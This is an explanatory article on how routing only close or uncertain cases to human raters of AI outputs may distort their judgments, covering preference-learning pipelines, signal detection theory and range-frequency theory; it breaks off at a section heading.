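# How filtering the comparisons people see distorts their judgments of AI outputs

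## What is filtered human feedback, and what could it change in the people who give it?

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments of a system's outputs, such as which of two answers is better, how good an answer is out of ten, or whether it contains a fault. Developers use these judgments to train and evaluate models, and overseers use them to monitor deployed systems. Feedback is filtered when a rule determines which outputs people see. Increasingly, an automated system does this filtering by judging the easy cases itself and passing the rest to people.

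A rater might spend her first months judging a chatbot's full range of answers, including excellent ones, dull but correct ones, nonsense, and occasionally something dangerous. Then her employer adds an AI rater that scores every answer and attaches a confidence to each score. If the confidence is high, the score stands, and if it is low, the answer goes to her. The subtitle of *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarizes this rule as "Accept When Confident, Escalate When Unsure". The nonsense and the excellent answers disappear from her queue, so she now spends the whole day on doubtful cases, although her instructions have not changed. After a month of this, she might no longer give a particular answer the mark she would have given it before. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the broader question of how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences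 among the field's open problems.

### What happens to the judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of such judgments. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. The reward model scores far more answers than any rater read, so a shift in the raters' standards would also affect the scores of answers they never saw.

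One comparison in the survey comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be right or both wrong.

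To turn choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so raters should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. With a gap of 3 they should pick A about 95 times in 100, and with a gap of 0.2 about 55 times, which is close to an even split. Training finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so choices between pairs carry no information about the general level of quality.

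Evaluations often rely on the same kind of data. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare two models' answers and may declare a tie. Other evaluations combine machine and human scores. For example, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a design in which a language model rates everything and people rate a subsample. People do more of their rating where the model's ratings predict human ones poorly. This also filters what people see, though less strictly than the rule our rater works under.

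Raters give feedback in one of three forms. An absolute rating is a score or category for one output on its own. Lambert's example runs from 1, "incorrect or unhelpful", to 5, for an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful; *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10. In a forced choice, the rater picks the better of two outputs and cannot call a tie. Arena allows ties, so its format is not strictly a forced choice. In a strength rating, the rater marks how much better one output is than the other. The scale may have five points with a tie in the middle, or eight points and no middle, as in early work by the AI company Anthropic. Lambert notes that the developers still reduced the eight points to better or worse before training the reward model.

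The feedback format affects which parts of a rater's judgment can change. In an absolute rating, the rater's sense of what "3" means can change, and in a strength rating, so can their sense of "much better". A forced choice has no scale to reinterpret, but a rater may still come to weigh an answer's qualities differently.

### Criterion and sensitivity

Some raters instead look for faults and answer yes or no. Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe such decisions, and *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) summarizes it. Every output gives the rater some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty outputs give more of it on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some faults hardly show and some sound answers look odd. The criterion is the level of evidence at which the rater starts to say yes. A yes to a faulty output is a hit, and a yes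 to a sound one is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' average evidence, in units of the spread within each group. It measures how well the rater can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, regardless of where she sets her criterion.

The hit rate alone cannot show whether a rater's sensitivity or her criterion has changed. A rater with a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the two averages catches 84% of the faults and wrongly flags 16% of the sound outputs. Suppose her hit rate drops to 69%. If she now demands more evidence before she calls anything a fault, her false alarm rate also drops, to 7%, and her d′ is still 2. If she has instead become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, with her criterion still in the middle, her false alarm rate rises to 31% and her d′ falls to 1. Skinner and Giesbrecht criticize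 decades of research on vigilance (how people watch for rare events) because much of it recorded only the detection rate. They also point out that when a rater hardly ever raises a false alarm to begin with, her false alarm rate has no room to fall, so the data cannot distinguish a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity.

### Four filters

"The rater sees only part of the outputs" can mean quite different things. Suppose there are 100 answers, ten at each quality level from 1 to 10, and those at level 4 or below count as faulty. Levels 1 to 3 are "clearly bad" and levels 8 to 10 are "clearly good". The last row shows a filter on pairs, which keeps only pairs whose two answers are at the same level.

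| Filter | Levels the rater sees | Share of faulty answers (prevalence) | Share right at the cut-off (levels 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–10 | 40% | 20% |
| Removes the clearly good | 1–7 | 57% | 29% |
| Removes the clearly bad | 4–10 | 14% | 29% |
| Removes both | 4–7 | 25% | 50% |
| Keeps only close pairs | 1–10 | 40% | 20%, but every choice is hard |

Removing the clearly good answers makes faults more common and leaves a mediocre 7 as the best answer in the stream. Removing the clearly bad ones makes faults rare and leaves only mild ones. Removing both narrows the range and leaves half of the remaining answers right at the cut-off, but faults can become more or less common. Here the share of faulty answers falls from 40% to 25%. If levels 5 and 6 also counted as faults, it would rise from 60% to 75%.

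Keeping only close pairs works differently from the other filters. It removes pairs whose answers differ widely in quality, but the rater may still see two terrible answers together and then two excellent ones. The full range of quality can therefore remain, and faults can be as common as before. Rating each answer on its own is no harder, but choosing between the two becomes very hard.

The stream's range matters because people may rate an output partly by its place among the others they have seen (the subject of range-frequency theory). Prevalence matters because people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Difficulty affects the results even if the rater's way of judging never changes.

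Real filters are messier than the table. The AI rater that filters comparisons for our chatbot rater acts on its own confidence, which is only a loose measure of quality. It will confidently settle some comparisons wrongly, and this can remove a glaring fault from the stream. Conversely, an AI rater with outdated knowledge might be undecided between Zuma and Ramaphosa when anyone who follows the news would decide at once. The cases an AI rater is unsure about will be harder for people only to the extent that people and AI raters find the same things hard.

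### A changed rater, harder cases, or the arithmetic

Suppose that after the filter is introduced, our rater agrees less often with her colleagues or with an expert's verdict. Her judgment may have drifted, meaning that she would now judge the same case differently than before. Researchers in educational testing have long worried about drift in essay marking, and in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, Park studies it with the tools described above. But agreement on a filtered stream can also fall for at least two other reasons, each of which could produce the whole effect alone.

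One reason raters agree less is that the cases are harder, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies. Two raters who judge independently and each pick the better answer 95% of the time will agree on about 91% of pairs. If the same raters see pairs with a gap of only 0.2, each will pick the better answer 55% of the time and they will agree on about half, even though neither rater has changed.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A diagnostic test is most likely to misclassify patients whose true values lie near the cut-off, so its measured accuracy depends on how many such patients are in the sample. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, many people lay near the threshold, and the test caught 85% of the sick and falsely flagged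 5% of the healthy. In the other, where sick and healthy stood further apart, the figures were 98% and 1%. (Doctors call the first figure in each pair "sensitivity", which is the hit rate and not d′.) The difference remains when accuracy is measured by d′, which is about 2.7 in the first population and 4.4 in the second. So a drop in d′ after a filter is introduced is weak evidence about the rater unless the cases are comparable. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* applies the opposite filter, dropping 241 intermediate blood samples and keeping 615 clear-cut ones to illustrate how much accuracy figures depend on the intermediate cases.

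The remaining explanation is that agreement statistics can change even when the raters and the difficulty of the cases do not. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when almost every case belongs to one category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who judged whether dogs' eyes were sound enough for breeding. They disagreed on only 7 of 60 left eyes, an agreement of 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the verdicts were "yes". When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the table so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. A filter that changes how common faults are can suddenly change a team's kappa in the same way.

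A subtler artefact affects the most natural check for drift, which is to have people mark already scored answers again and compare the averages. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the same pattern of scoring can look like no change, a shift of 0.4 points one way or a shift of 0.3 the other way, depending only on which answers the analyst selected for rescoring. Suppose a scorer gives 1 and 2 equally often, whatever the earlier score was, so her average is always 1.5. If the sample holds 90 earlier 2s and 10 earlier 1s, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and she seems to have become harsher. If it holds 80 earlier 1s and 20 earlier 2s, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and she seems to have become more lenient. Real scorers are far better than that, but any randomness in their scoring can create the same false shifts. Donoghue,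 McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, note that the problem extends to cases where a scoring engine marks the papers first and a selected sample then goes to other raters, which is very nearly the position of our chatbot rater.

Isolating drift requires having the same case judged at different times. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes how to do this for AI judges that monitor a product. The monitor regularly sends the current judge a set of old items with frozen human labels, and because the items never change, only a change in the judge can move their scores. The same reasoning applies to people, with the complications that they may remember an item and that their judgments are inconsistent even without drift. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM rater who scored the same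 exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on three occasions. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by one person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. They think judgments are more likely to be stable when one answer is clearly better, and most filters remove those clear cases. Some of the inconsistency that appears after filtering may therefore have existed before, when it was less noticeable among the many easy cases.

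## Which AI pipelines pass only close or uncertain cases to people?

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have proposed many ways to use them only where they help most. Some methods send people close pairs. Others send a machine's likely mistakes or prompts of moderate difficulty, and one large project gave its raters the clearest cases first. Raters would see quite different comparisons under these filters, so there is no reason to expect the filters to all affect them in the same way.

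### Why close pairs are informative

The argument for close pairs follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the gap between two answers' scores, and a rater picks the better answer with probability p. Each choice shifts the estimate in proportion to how unexpected it was, up by 1 − p if the rater picks the better answer and down by p if not. The variance of this shift, p(1 − p), is called the Fisher information, and it measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity.

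For an even pair, p is 0.5 and the information from one comparison is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. For a pair whose better answer wins 95% of the time, the information is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The developer therefore needs about five comparisons of the clear pair to learn as much about its gap as they would learn about the even pair's gap from one. After 100 comparisons of each, the standard error of the estimated gap would be about 0.2 for the even pair and 0.46 for the clear one.

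However, information falls slowly at first as a pair moves away from an even split. A pair whose better answer wins 73% of the time provides 0.20, about four-fifths of the maximum. By this formula, developers have good reason to skip lopsided pairs, but only weak reason to prefer near-ties to moderately close pairs. Some school assessments pair essays of similar standing based on the same reasoning.

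In practice, a reward model computes scores from features of the answers rather than estimating each pair's gap separately, so each comparison also gives it information about other pairs. For a simple reward model, Liu, Shi and Sun show that the amount of information depends on p(1 − p) and on how much the two answers' features differ. Two answers that differ only by a comma are evenly matched, but comparing them gives the model almost no information. A more useful pair might be a brief correct answer and a long correct one full of caveats. A rater who sees many such pairs has to weigh one quality against another rather than look for tiny differences.

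### Active preference learning

In active preference learning, an algorithm trains a reward model on the labels collected so far, uses it to choose the next pairs to label, and retrains it once those labels are in. The simplest rule for choosing is uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated gap. This rule filters for close pairs most directly, but the estimates are poor early in training, so many of the chosen pairs will not really be close.

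Optimal-design methods choose comparisons that make the whole model more precise. A D-optimal method reduces the overall uncertainty about the model's weights, and a G-optimal method reduces the largest uncertainty about the gap between any two outputs' scores. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that these criteria depend on the width of a confidence interval but not on its location. If a gap could be anywhere from 1 to 5, a G-optimal method may select that pair for more labels even though the same output wins across the whole range. Raters would therefore still see some clear cases.

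Zhao and Jun propose choosing the pair whose winner is least certain, measured by how far the confidence interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. An interval from −0.5 to 1.5 scores 0.5. An interval from 1 to 5 already excludes zero, so it scores below zero and the method doesn't choose that pair. In their example, the pairs are unrelated and all have a gap of 1, except for one much closer pair. With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1 for the close one, their formulas give roughly 10,000 labels for a G-optimal method and 200 for theirs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. About half of those 200 labels would go to the close pair.

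Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset (HH), which contains pairs of chatbot answers with a recorded human choice for each. The algorithms received labels in batches of 50, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule produced the most accurate reward models. D-optimal design did well early and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to their rule's accuracy.

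In a test with 100 artificial pairs, 60 were easy and 40 were hard, and the hard ones all resembled each other. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on the hard pairs, left many of the easy ones unsettled, and did clearly worse than every other method, including random selection. So collecting labels only on close pairs can be a poor choice for the developer even if it has no effect on the rater.

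Other recent work keeps clear pairs but compares them less often. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) weights pairs in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one output is preferred to the other. A pair with p = 50% therefore gets about five times as many comparisons as a pair with p = 95%.

These gains do not always appear when people supply the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies active selection to simulated control tasks, mostly with a program choosing the better of two movements. When the researchers used labels from crowdworkers instead, none of the active methods they tried beat random selection. One of several possible causes is that the labels came from many people, while the proposed method assumes a single annotator.

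### RLTHF: the machine's likely mistakes

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) directs human effort to pairs that a machine has probably labelled wrongly. A language model, such as GPT-4o, first labels every pair, and those labels are used to train a reward model. The reward model then scores both answers in each pair, and the pairs are sorted by the score of the answer the language model chose minus the score of the one it rejected.

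At the top of the list, GPT-4o and the reward model both strongly favour the same answer, and GPT-4o's labels are mostly right. Towards the bottom, the reward model gives the two answers similar scores or scores the one GPT-4o rejected higher. The method uses two sharp bends in the sorted curve as rough boundaries. It keeps GPT-4o's labels above the upper bend. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly favours the rejected answer, it reverses GPT-4o's label without human review. People start labelling just above that zone. The researchers then retrain the reward model, counting each human label four times by default, and repeat the process.

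This filter does not select for close pairs, because Xu and colleagues avoid using human labels in the region between the two bends, where they expect GPT-4o to be right only slightly more than half the time. Some of the pairs that people do receive may be hard for everyone, but others may be easy for people and hard only for GPT-4o. A rater who sees these pairs could choose more confidently than one who sees close pairs. If she could also see GPT-4o's label, she might learn to expect it to be wrong.

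The datasets were HH, with 161,000 training pairs, and a set of 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. With human labels for 6% of HH, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues report that this matches full human annotation. They also trained language models on the resulting data and had another AI model compare these models' answers with a baseline's. On HH, the RLTHF model won 58.1% of these comparisons, against 55.7% for a model trained entirely on human labels and 52.5% for one that used as many human labels as RLTHF but on randomly chosen pairs.

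No one labelled the selected pairs during these experiments. For the "human" labels, Xu and colleagues took the choices already stored in the datasets and trained a reward model on all of them. They reversed every choice the model disagreed with, which changed 25% of the HH labels and 20% of the summary labels, and treated the result as the truth. They argued that both datasets contain many human errors, and that these errors mix with the hard cases RLTHF selects. This is a sensible way to test a selection algorithm, but it replaces the raters' actual answers on the cases where raters are least reliable. The 6–7% figure therefore shows how few labels are enough if those labels are unusually clean.

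Xu and colleagues also suggest that a lighter workload would reduce human error. It may, but the cases left for raters would also be harder on average, and an experiment with stored labels cannot show which effect is larger.

### HyPER: the best mix of human and machine labels

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes HyPER, a method from the research institute Ai2 that chooses a whole mix of human and machine labels instead of ranking pairs by uncertainty. The researchers first collected MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons with labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixes of these labels and measured each model's score on RewardBench, a standard test. They then fitted a regression to predict that score from the kinds of cases that had human labels, described by features such as prompt length and the similarity of the two answers.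 They could then simulate many other mixes and pick the one with the best predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat the fully human dataset on RewardBench. The researchers found similar patterns in the Helpsteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex requirements. Miranda suggests this is because simple cases may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the machine.

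HyPER's filter thus acts mainly on the prompts. A rater could still see excellent and terrible answers, and pairs that differ greatly in quality, so her sense of the range of quality is less likely to change than under a filter that removes clear cases. But she might no longer see plainly harmless or plainly dangerous requests, which could matter if she also has to judge whether answers are safe.

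### Skywork-Reward-V2: clear cases for people

The company Skywork AI used people and language models to build a collection of 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage with eight rounds of human and machine labelling, followed by a much larger stage with no human labelling.

In each round of the initial stage, the team tested its current reward model on human-labelled pairs. For each pair, an algorithm retrieved similar unlabelled pairs, and it retrieved more where the reward model did worse. It retrieved up to eight if the model scored the wrong answer higher, four if the model gave the right answer a 60% chance, and one if the model gave it a 95% chance. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

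So the language models labelled pairs chosen according to the machine's weaknesses, while Liu and colleagues gave human raters objective and uncontroversial pairs first. They did this because many pairs in the pool were too ambiguous to judge, such as two answers that asked the user for clarification in slightly different words. They also discarded pairs when the rater could not tell which answer was better. Human raters worked on only part of the roughly one million pairs in this stage, plus an initial set of 80,000, so they labelled less than 3% of the collection.

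The best reward model trained on the curated 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Human work seems to have mattered a great deal, since in an experiment on the first round, human curation raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

If the raters' standards shift in such a project, it may be because the raters get out of practice with subjective questions, which made up about a quarter of the pool. A lack of clear cases is unlikely to be the cause.

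### Uncertain cases that go to another model

Some pipelines send uncertain cases to another model instead of a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, describes a system in which a cheap reward model scores a pair when its uncertainty is low and otherwise passes the pair to a more expensive language model. This worked better than sending random pairs to the expensive model at the same cost.

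*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division of labour for mathematics and physics problems. The system generates eight answers to each question, measures how many reach the same result, and sends the questions with the least agreement to an "oracle" for checking. Because a model can give the same wrong answer eight times, the system also sends some high-agreement questions, choosing those least like the problems it has already solved correctly. In the final round of one experiment, the model's answers to 83% to 87% of these high-agreement questions were wrong, depending on the dataset, and a filter based only on agreement would have accepted them.

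The method allows for a human oracle, but the experiments used GPT-5, which checked 300 cases per round. Xu, Parmar and colleagues conclude that strong language models can replace people in this role. Their evidence covers questions with objectively correct answers, so it does not show whether this holds for judgments of tone, helpfulness or safety. If developers put a strong model between the first machine and the human raters, the raters would see only the cases that both had failed to settle. A later section covers Google DeepMind's study of confidence-based routing with human raters.

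### The assumption of a fixed rater

These methods differ in what they select, but most of their tests have something in common:

| Method | Cases selected for labelling | Amount | Source of labels in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Smallest estimated gap | Batches of 50 | Stored human choices |
| Zhao and Jun | Winner furthest from settled | Batches of 50 | Stored human choices |
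| RLTHF | Likely machine mistakes | 6–7% | Stored human choices, 20–25% of them reversed |
| HyPER | Mix with the best predicted result | About 37% | Human choices collected before routing |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Objective, uncontroversial pairs first | Under 3% | People working during the project |
| CoAct | Low agreement, plus unusual high-agreement cases | 300 per round | GPT-5 |

A stored label stays the same no matter which pairs the algorithm selected before it, so tests that use stored labels cannot detect any effect of the selected pairs on the rater. The savings found in these tests are based on answers people gave before the filter existed.

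Skywork's raters worked during the selection process, and one of the project's experiments shows that the usefulness of their labels depended on the conditions they worked under. The same people labelled three sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had machine-written notes on what to look for, and 3.2 points when they had search engines, AI assistants and the full instructions. The team had matched the three sets for type of task, objectivity and controversy, so the comparison shows the effect of information and tools. To measure how the mix of pairs affected the raters, the team would have had to vary the mix and keep the tools the same.

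The usual mathematical models also leave out the other comparisons a rater sees. In Zhao and Jun's model, the probability of a choice depends only on the two answers being compared. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common extension that gives each rater a reliability, β, which multiplies the gap between the answers' scores. Halving β therefore has the same effect on a rater's choices as halving every gap. Many methods treat β as constant across contexts, although some let it vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

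*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from people's comparisons of movements, notes that Bradley–Terry models typically don't account for attention. It adds weights for how much each feature influences a person's answer to each question. This allows the same person to respond differently to different questions, but the weights don't capture how earlier questions affect the current answer.

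The argument that close pairs provide more information depends on β staying constant. With β included, the information in one comparison is β² × p(1 − p). Suppose a long run of close pairs tires or bores a rater until her β drops from 1 to 0.5. An even pair would then provide 0.0625 instead of 0.25, losing almost all of its fivefold advantage over the 0.05 that a clear pair provides when she is fresh.

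The developer would also have trouble noticing the change, because the filter removes the clear pairs, where a less reliable rater is easiest to spot. On pairs with a gap of 3, the same drop in β would reduce the rate at which the rater picks the better answer from 95% to 82%, which even a modest sample would reveal. On pairs with a gap of 0.2, the rate would fall only from 55% to 52.5%.

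## How does the rating of one output depend on the others a rater has seen?

People tend to rate an item partly by comparing it with others they have seen. The same salary looks better when most colleagues earn less, and people rate the same drink as sweeter when the others they taste are less sweet. The most thoroughly tested account of these effects is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s.

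### Range-frequency theory

The theory treats a rating as a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes it as:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R = (s − min) / (max − min)

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Here s is how good the item seems to the rater, min and max are the values of the worst and best items in the context, rank counts up from the worst item, and N is the number of items. R, F and J all run from 0 to 1, and a rating on a 7-point scale is 1 + 6J. R reflects a habit of giving each point on the scale an equal share of the range, and F reflects a habit of using each point equally often. The weight w determines how much the range counts. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) cites a summary of studies that puts w at about 0.5.

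Suppose a rater sees answers whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An answer of quality 45 has an R and an F of 0.45, so its rating is 1 + 6 × 0.45, or 3.7. An answer of quality 55 gets 4.3. Then suppose a filter leaves only answers from 40 to 60, still evenly spread. The answer at 45 is now a quarter of the way up the range and beats a quarter of the other answers, so its rating drops to 2.5. The answer at 55 rises to 5.5. The gap between their ratings grows from 0.6 points to 3, although neither answer has changed.

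The table applies the same calculation to the four filters from the first section. It assumes one answer at each quality level from 1 to 10, a 7-point scale, and a rater who compares answers only with those in her current stream.

| Filter | Levels the rater sees | Rating of a level 5 answer | Rating of a level 6 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–10 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Removes the clearly good | 1–7 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
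| Removes the clearly bad | 4–10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Removes both | 4–7 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Keeps only close pairs | 1–10 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The effect of filtering therefore depends on which answers it removes. Removing bad answers makes the rater harsher on the ones that remain, and removing good answers makes her more lenient. Removing both makes her exaggerate the differences between the remaining answers. A filter that keeps only pairs of similar quality, but covers all quality levels, should not change absolute ratings.

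In these examples w makes no difference, because R and F are equal for each item when the qualities are evenly spread. They differ when the stream is skewed. Suppose a filter removed most of the good answers but missed one, which could leave 11 answers with qualities of 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 100. The answer at 50 is halfway up the range, so R is 0.5, but it ranks ninth from the bottom, so F is 0.8. With w at 0.5, J is 0.65 and the rating is 4.9. In the mirror image of this stream, which has one terrible answer and mostly good ones, the answer at 50 ranks third from the bottom and is rated only 3.1.

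This matters when developers pool ratings from different streams. An answer of quality 60 in the mostly good stream gets 4.0, which is lower than the rating of the quality-50 answer in the mostly weak stream. Within each stream, the better answer always gets the higher rating, so the error appears only in the combined data.

Averages can also mislead. Since ranks are always evenly spaced, F averages 0.5 in any stream, and Parducci derives a simple formula for the average judgment:

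average J = 0.5 + w × (average s − midpoint of the range) / (max − min)

The average rating thus depends on how lopsided the spread of quality is, not on how good the answers are. If a filter removes every answer below 50 from an even spread, the average quality rises from 50 to 75, but the average rating remains 4.0. A developer who monitored only the average rating would not notice that the answers had improved or that raters had become stricter.

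### Money, squares and sugar

Parducci tested the formula by having people win small amounts of money. On each trial, a participant turned over one of three cards, all of equal value, won the amount shown and rated how satisfying it was from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly larger amounts, and the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly smaller amounts. Both groups won an average of 14 cents per trial. The first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4, close to the 4.5 and 3.5 that the theory predicts with w at 0.5. None of the 30 people in the second group averaged as high as 4.5.

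The theory also predicts that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins would lower the group's average rating to 4.0, even though its members would earn more. The larger prize widens the range and makes the other wins seem smaller. By the same logic, a few outstanding answers that get past a filter could lower the ratings of all the others.

Parducci also compiled ten comparisons of differently skewed contexts, covering money, the sizes of squares, the number of dots in a pattern, sweetness, numbers and the pleasantness of faces. In all ten, an item near the middle of the range got a higher rating when most of the other items were low. The differences ran from 0.11 to 0.42 of the scale's length, or about 0.7 to 2.5 points on a 7-point scale. He used the datasets available to him, and nine of the ten came from his own work, alone or with colleagues, so they are better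 evidence of the effect's direction than of its typical size.

The size of this effect may depend on the design of the scale. Parducci and Wedell found in 1986 that skewing the set of items people see matters less when the scale has more response categories, and more when the items come at more distinct levels. Chatbot answers vary almost continuously in quality, so their ratings may be especially prone to the effect. Replacing a 5-point or 7-point scale with a much finer one might be an easy way to reduce it.

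A finer rating scale does not reliably stop the other items a person has seen from shifting their ratings. Schifferstein and Frijters (1992), in *Contextual and sequential effects on judgments of sweetness intensity*, tested the extreme case, a line on which people can mark any point. Each of 24 students tasted 50 sugar solutions at five concentrations, using a 7-point scale for half of the session and a 150-millimetre line for the other half. Some students tasted mostly weak solutions and others mostly strong ones. Those who tasted mostly weak solutions gave the same concentration higher ratings, and the shift was about as large on the line as on the 7-point scale. Two earlier unpublished studies the paper describes had conflicting results. One found no context effect with a 200-millimetre line when people rated the seriousness of crimes and the likableness of vegetables, while the other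 found the usual effect for sweetness.

The students' ratings in this experiment shifted even though they had fixed reference points. At the start and again halfway through, they tasted plain water and a solution stronger than any in the test, which the instructions defined as the two ends of the scale. Range-frequency theory can explain the shift, because these references fix the range but don't stop people from also judging each solution by its rank among the others.

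### Is the average enough?

An older account, Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, reduces the context to a single number, a weighted average of everything relevant that a person has experienced. On this view, people judge each new item by how far it lies above or below that average, which includes experiences from before the experiment. Birnbaum and Rouvere give an example from 1963, in which researchers asked people at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about 10 answered 36 on average, college students 41, and people in their seventies 49.

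Adaptation-level theory and range-frequency theory both predict that when a filter removes the bad answers, raising the average, the remaining answers will get lower ratings. Their predictions differ when a filter removes both extremes. If the stream narrows from 0–100 to 40–60, its average is still 50, so adaptation-level theory predicts no change in the ratings of answers at 45 and 55. Range-frequency theory predicts that the gap between those ratings will grow fivefold.

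Birnbaum and Rouvere compared these two theories and four others in experiments on pay. They asked people to imagine finding a list of the salaries of equally qualified colleagues doing the same job, and to rate from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each salary. The first experiment used two lists of 22 salaries. Both ran from $40,000 to $52,000, but the salaries clustered in different places. Participants rated a salary of $46,000 higher on the second list, where it was fourteenth from the bottom, than on the first, where it was ninth. If they had been comparing it with the average, they would have rated it the same or lower on the second list, which had a slightly higher average. The curves of rating against salary for the two lists crossed twice, as range-frequency theory predicts. Adaptation-level theory can't produce this pattern, and neither can three rival theories that summarize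 the list by its average together with its spread or end points.

According to decision by sampling, the remaining alternative, people use only rank. The second experiment tested this by changing the end points of the list. The lowest salary was either $26,000 or $40,000 and the highest either $52,000 or $70,000, while 13 salaries in between kept the same ranks on all four lists. If people used only rank, the ratings of those 13 salaries would have been the same on every list, but they were highest on the list from $26,000 to $52,000 and lowest on the list from $40,000 to $70,000. Ratings also rose most steeply with salary on the narrowest list, from $40,000 to $52,000. A filter that removes both extremes should exaggerate differences in the same way. Only range-frequency theory fitted the main results of both experiments.

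The ratings followed the predicted pattern well, but the differences between them were smaller than predicted. In the first experiment, average ratings ran from 1.6 to 5.6, while the theory predicts a 1 for the worst salary and a 7 for the best. In the second, the differences between the lists were smaller than the simple version of the theory predicts. Birnbaum and Rouvere think people kept the ends of the scale free for salaries they knew from outside the experiment.

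Of the 325 people in the first experiment, 57 gave every salary the same rating, including 14 who rated them all 7 and 34 who rated them all 1, some of whom commented that nobody could live on so little. Another 34 people gave a 1 to everything except the top salary. The main results exclude these people and a few others with unusual answers. Full-time workers earning more than $52,000 rated the listed salaries lower than those earning less did.

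A rater who has spent months on a chatbot's full range of answers remembers both nonsense and excellent answers, and these memories should hold her ratings steady for a time after the filter is introduced. Suppose that half of her context is still the old stream from 0 to 100, half is the new one from 40 to 60, and she still remembers both extremes. The answer at 45 then has an R of 0.45 and an F of 0.35, halfway between its old value of 0.45 and its filtered value of 0.25, which gives a rating of 3.4. This is much closer to the original 3.7 than to the 2.5 of a rater who has forgotten the old stream. A new recruit who has seen only filtered answers would rate it 2.5 from the start, unless she brought standards from elsewhere.

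We don't know how quickly an experienced rater would move from 3.7 towards 2.5. Birnbaum and Rouvere got a fairly good fit by averaging people's prior context with the experimental one, but they consider two lists too few to determine how contexts combine. Their experiments also took place in one sitting, so they provide little evidence about how ratings would change over weeks of work.

### Do the answers look different, or only the numbers?

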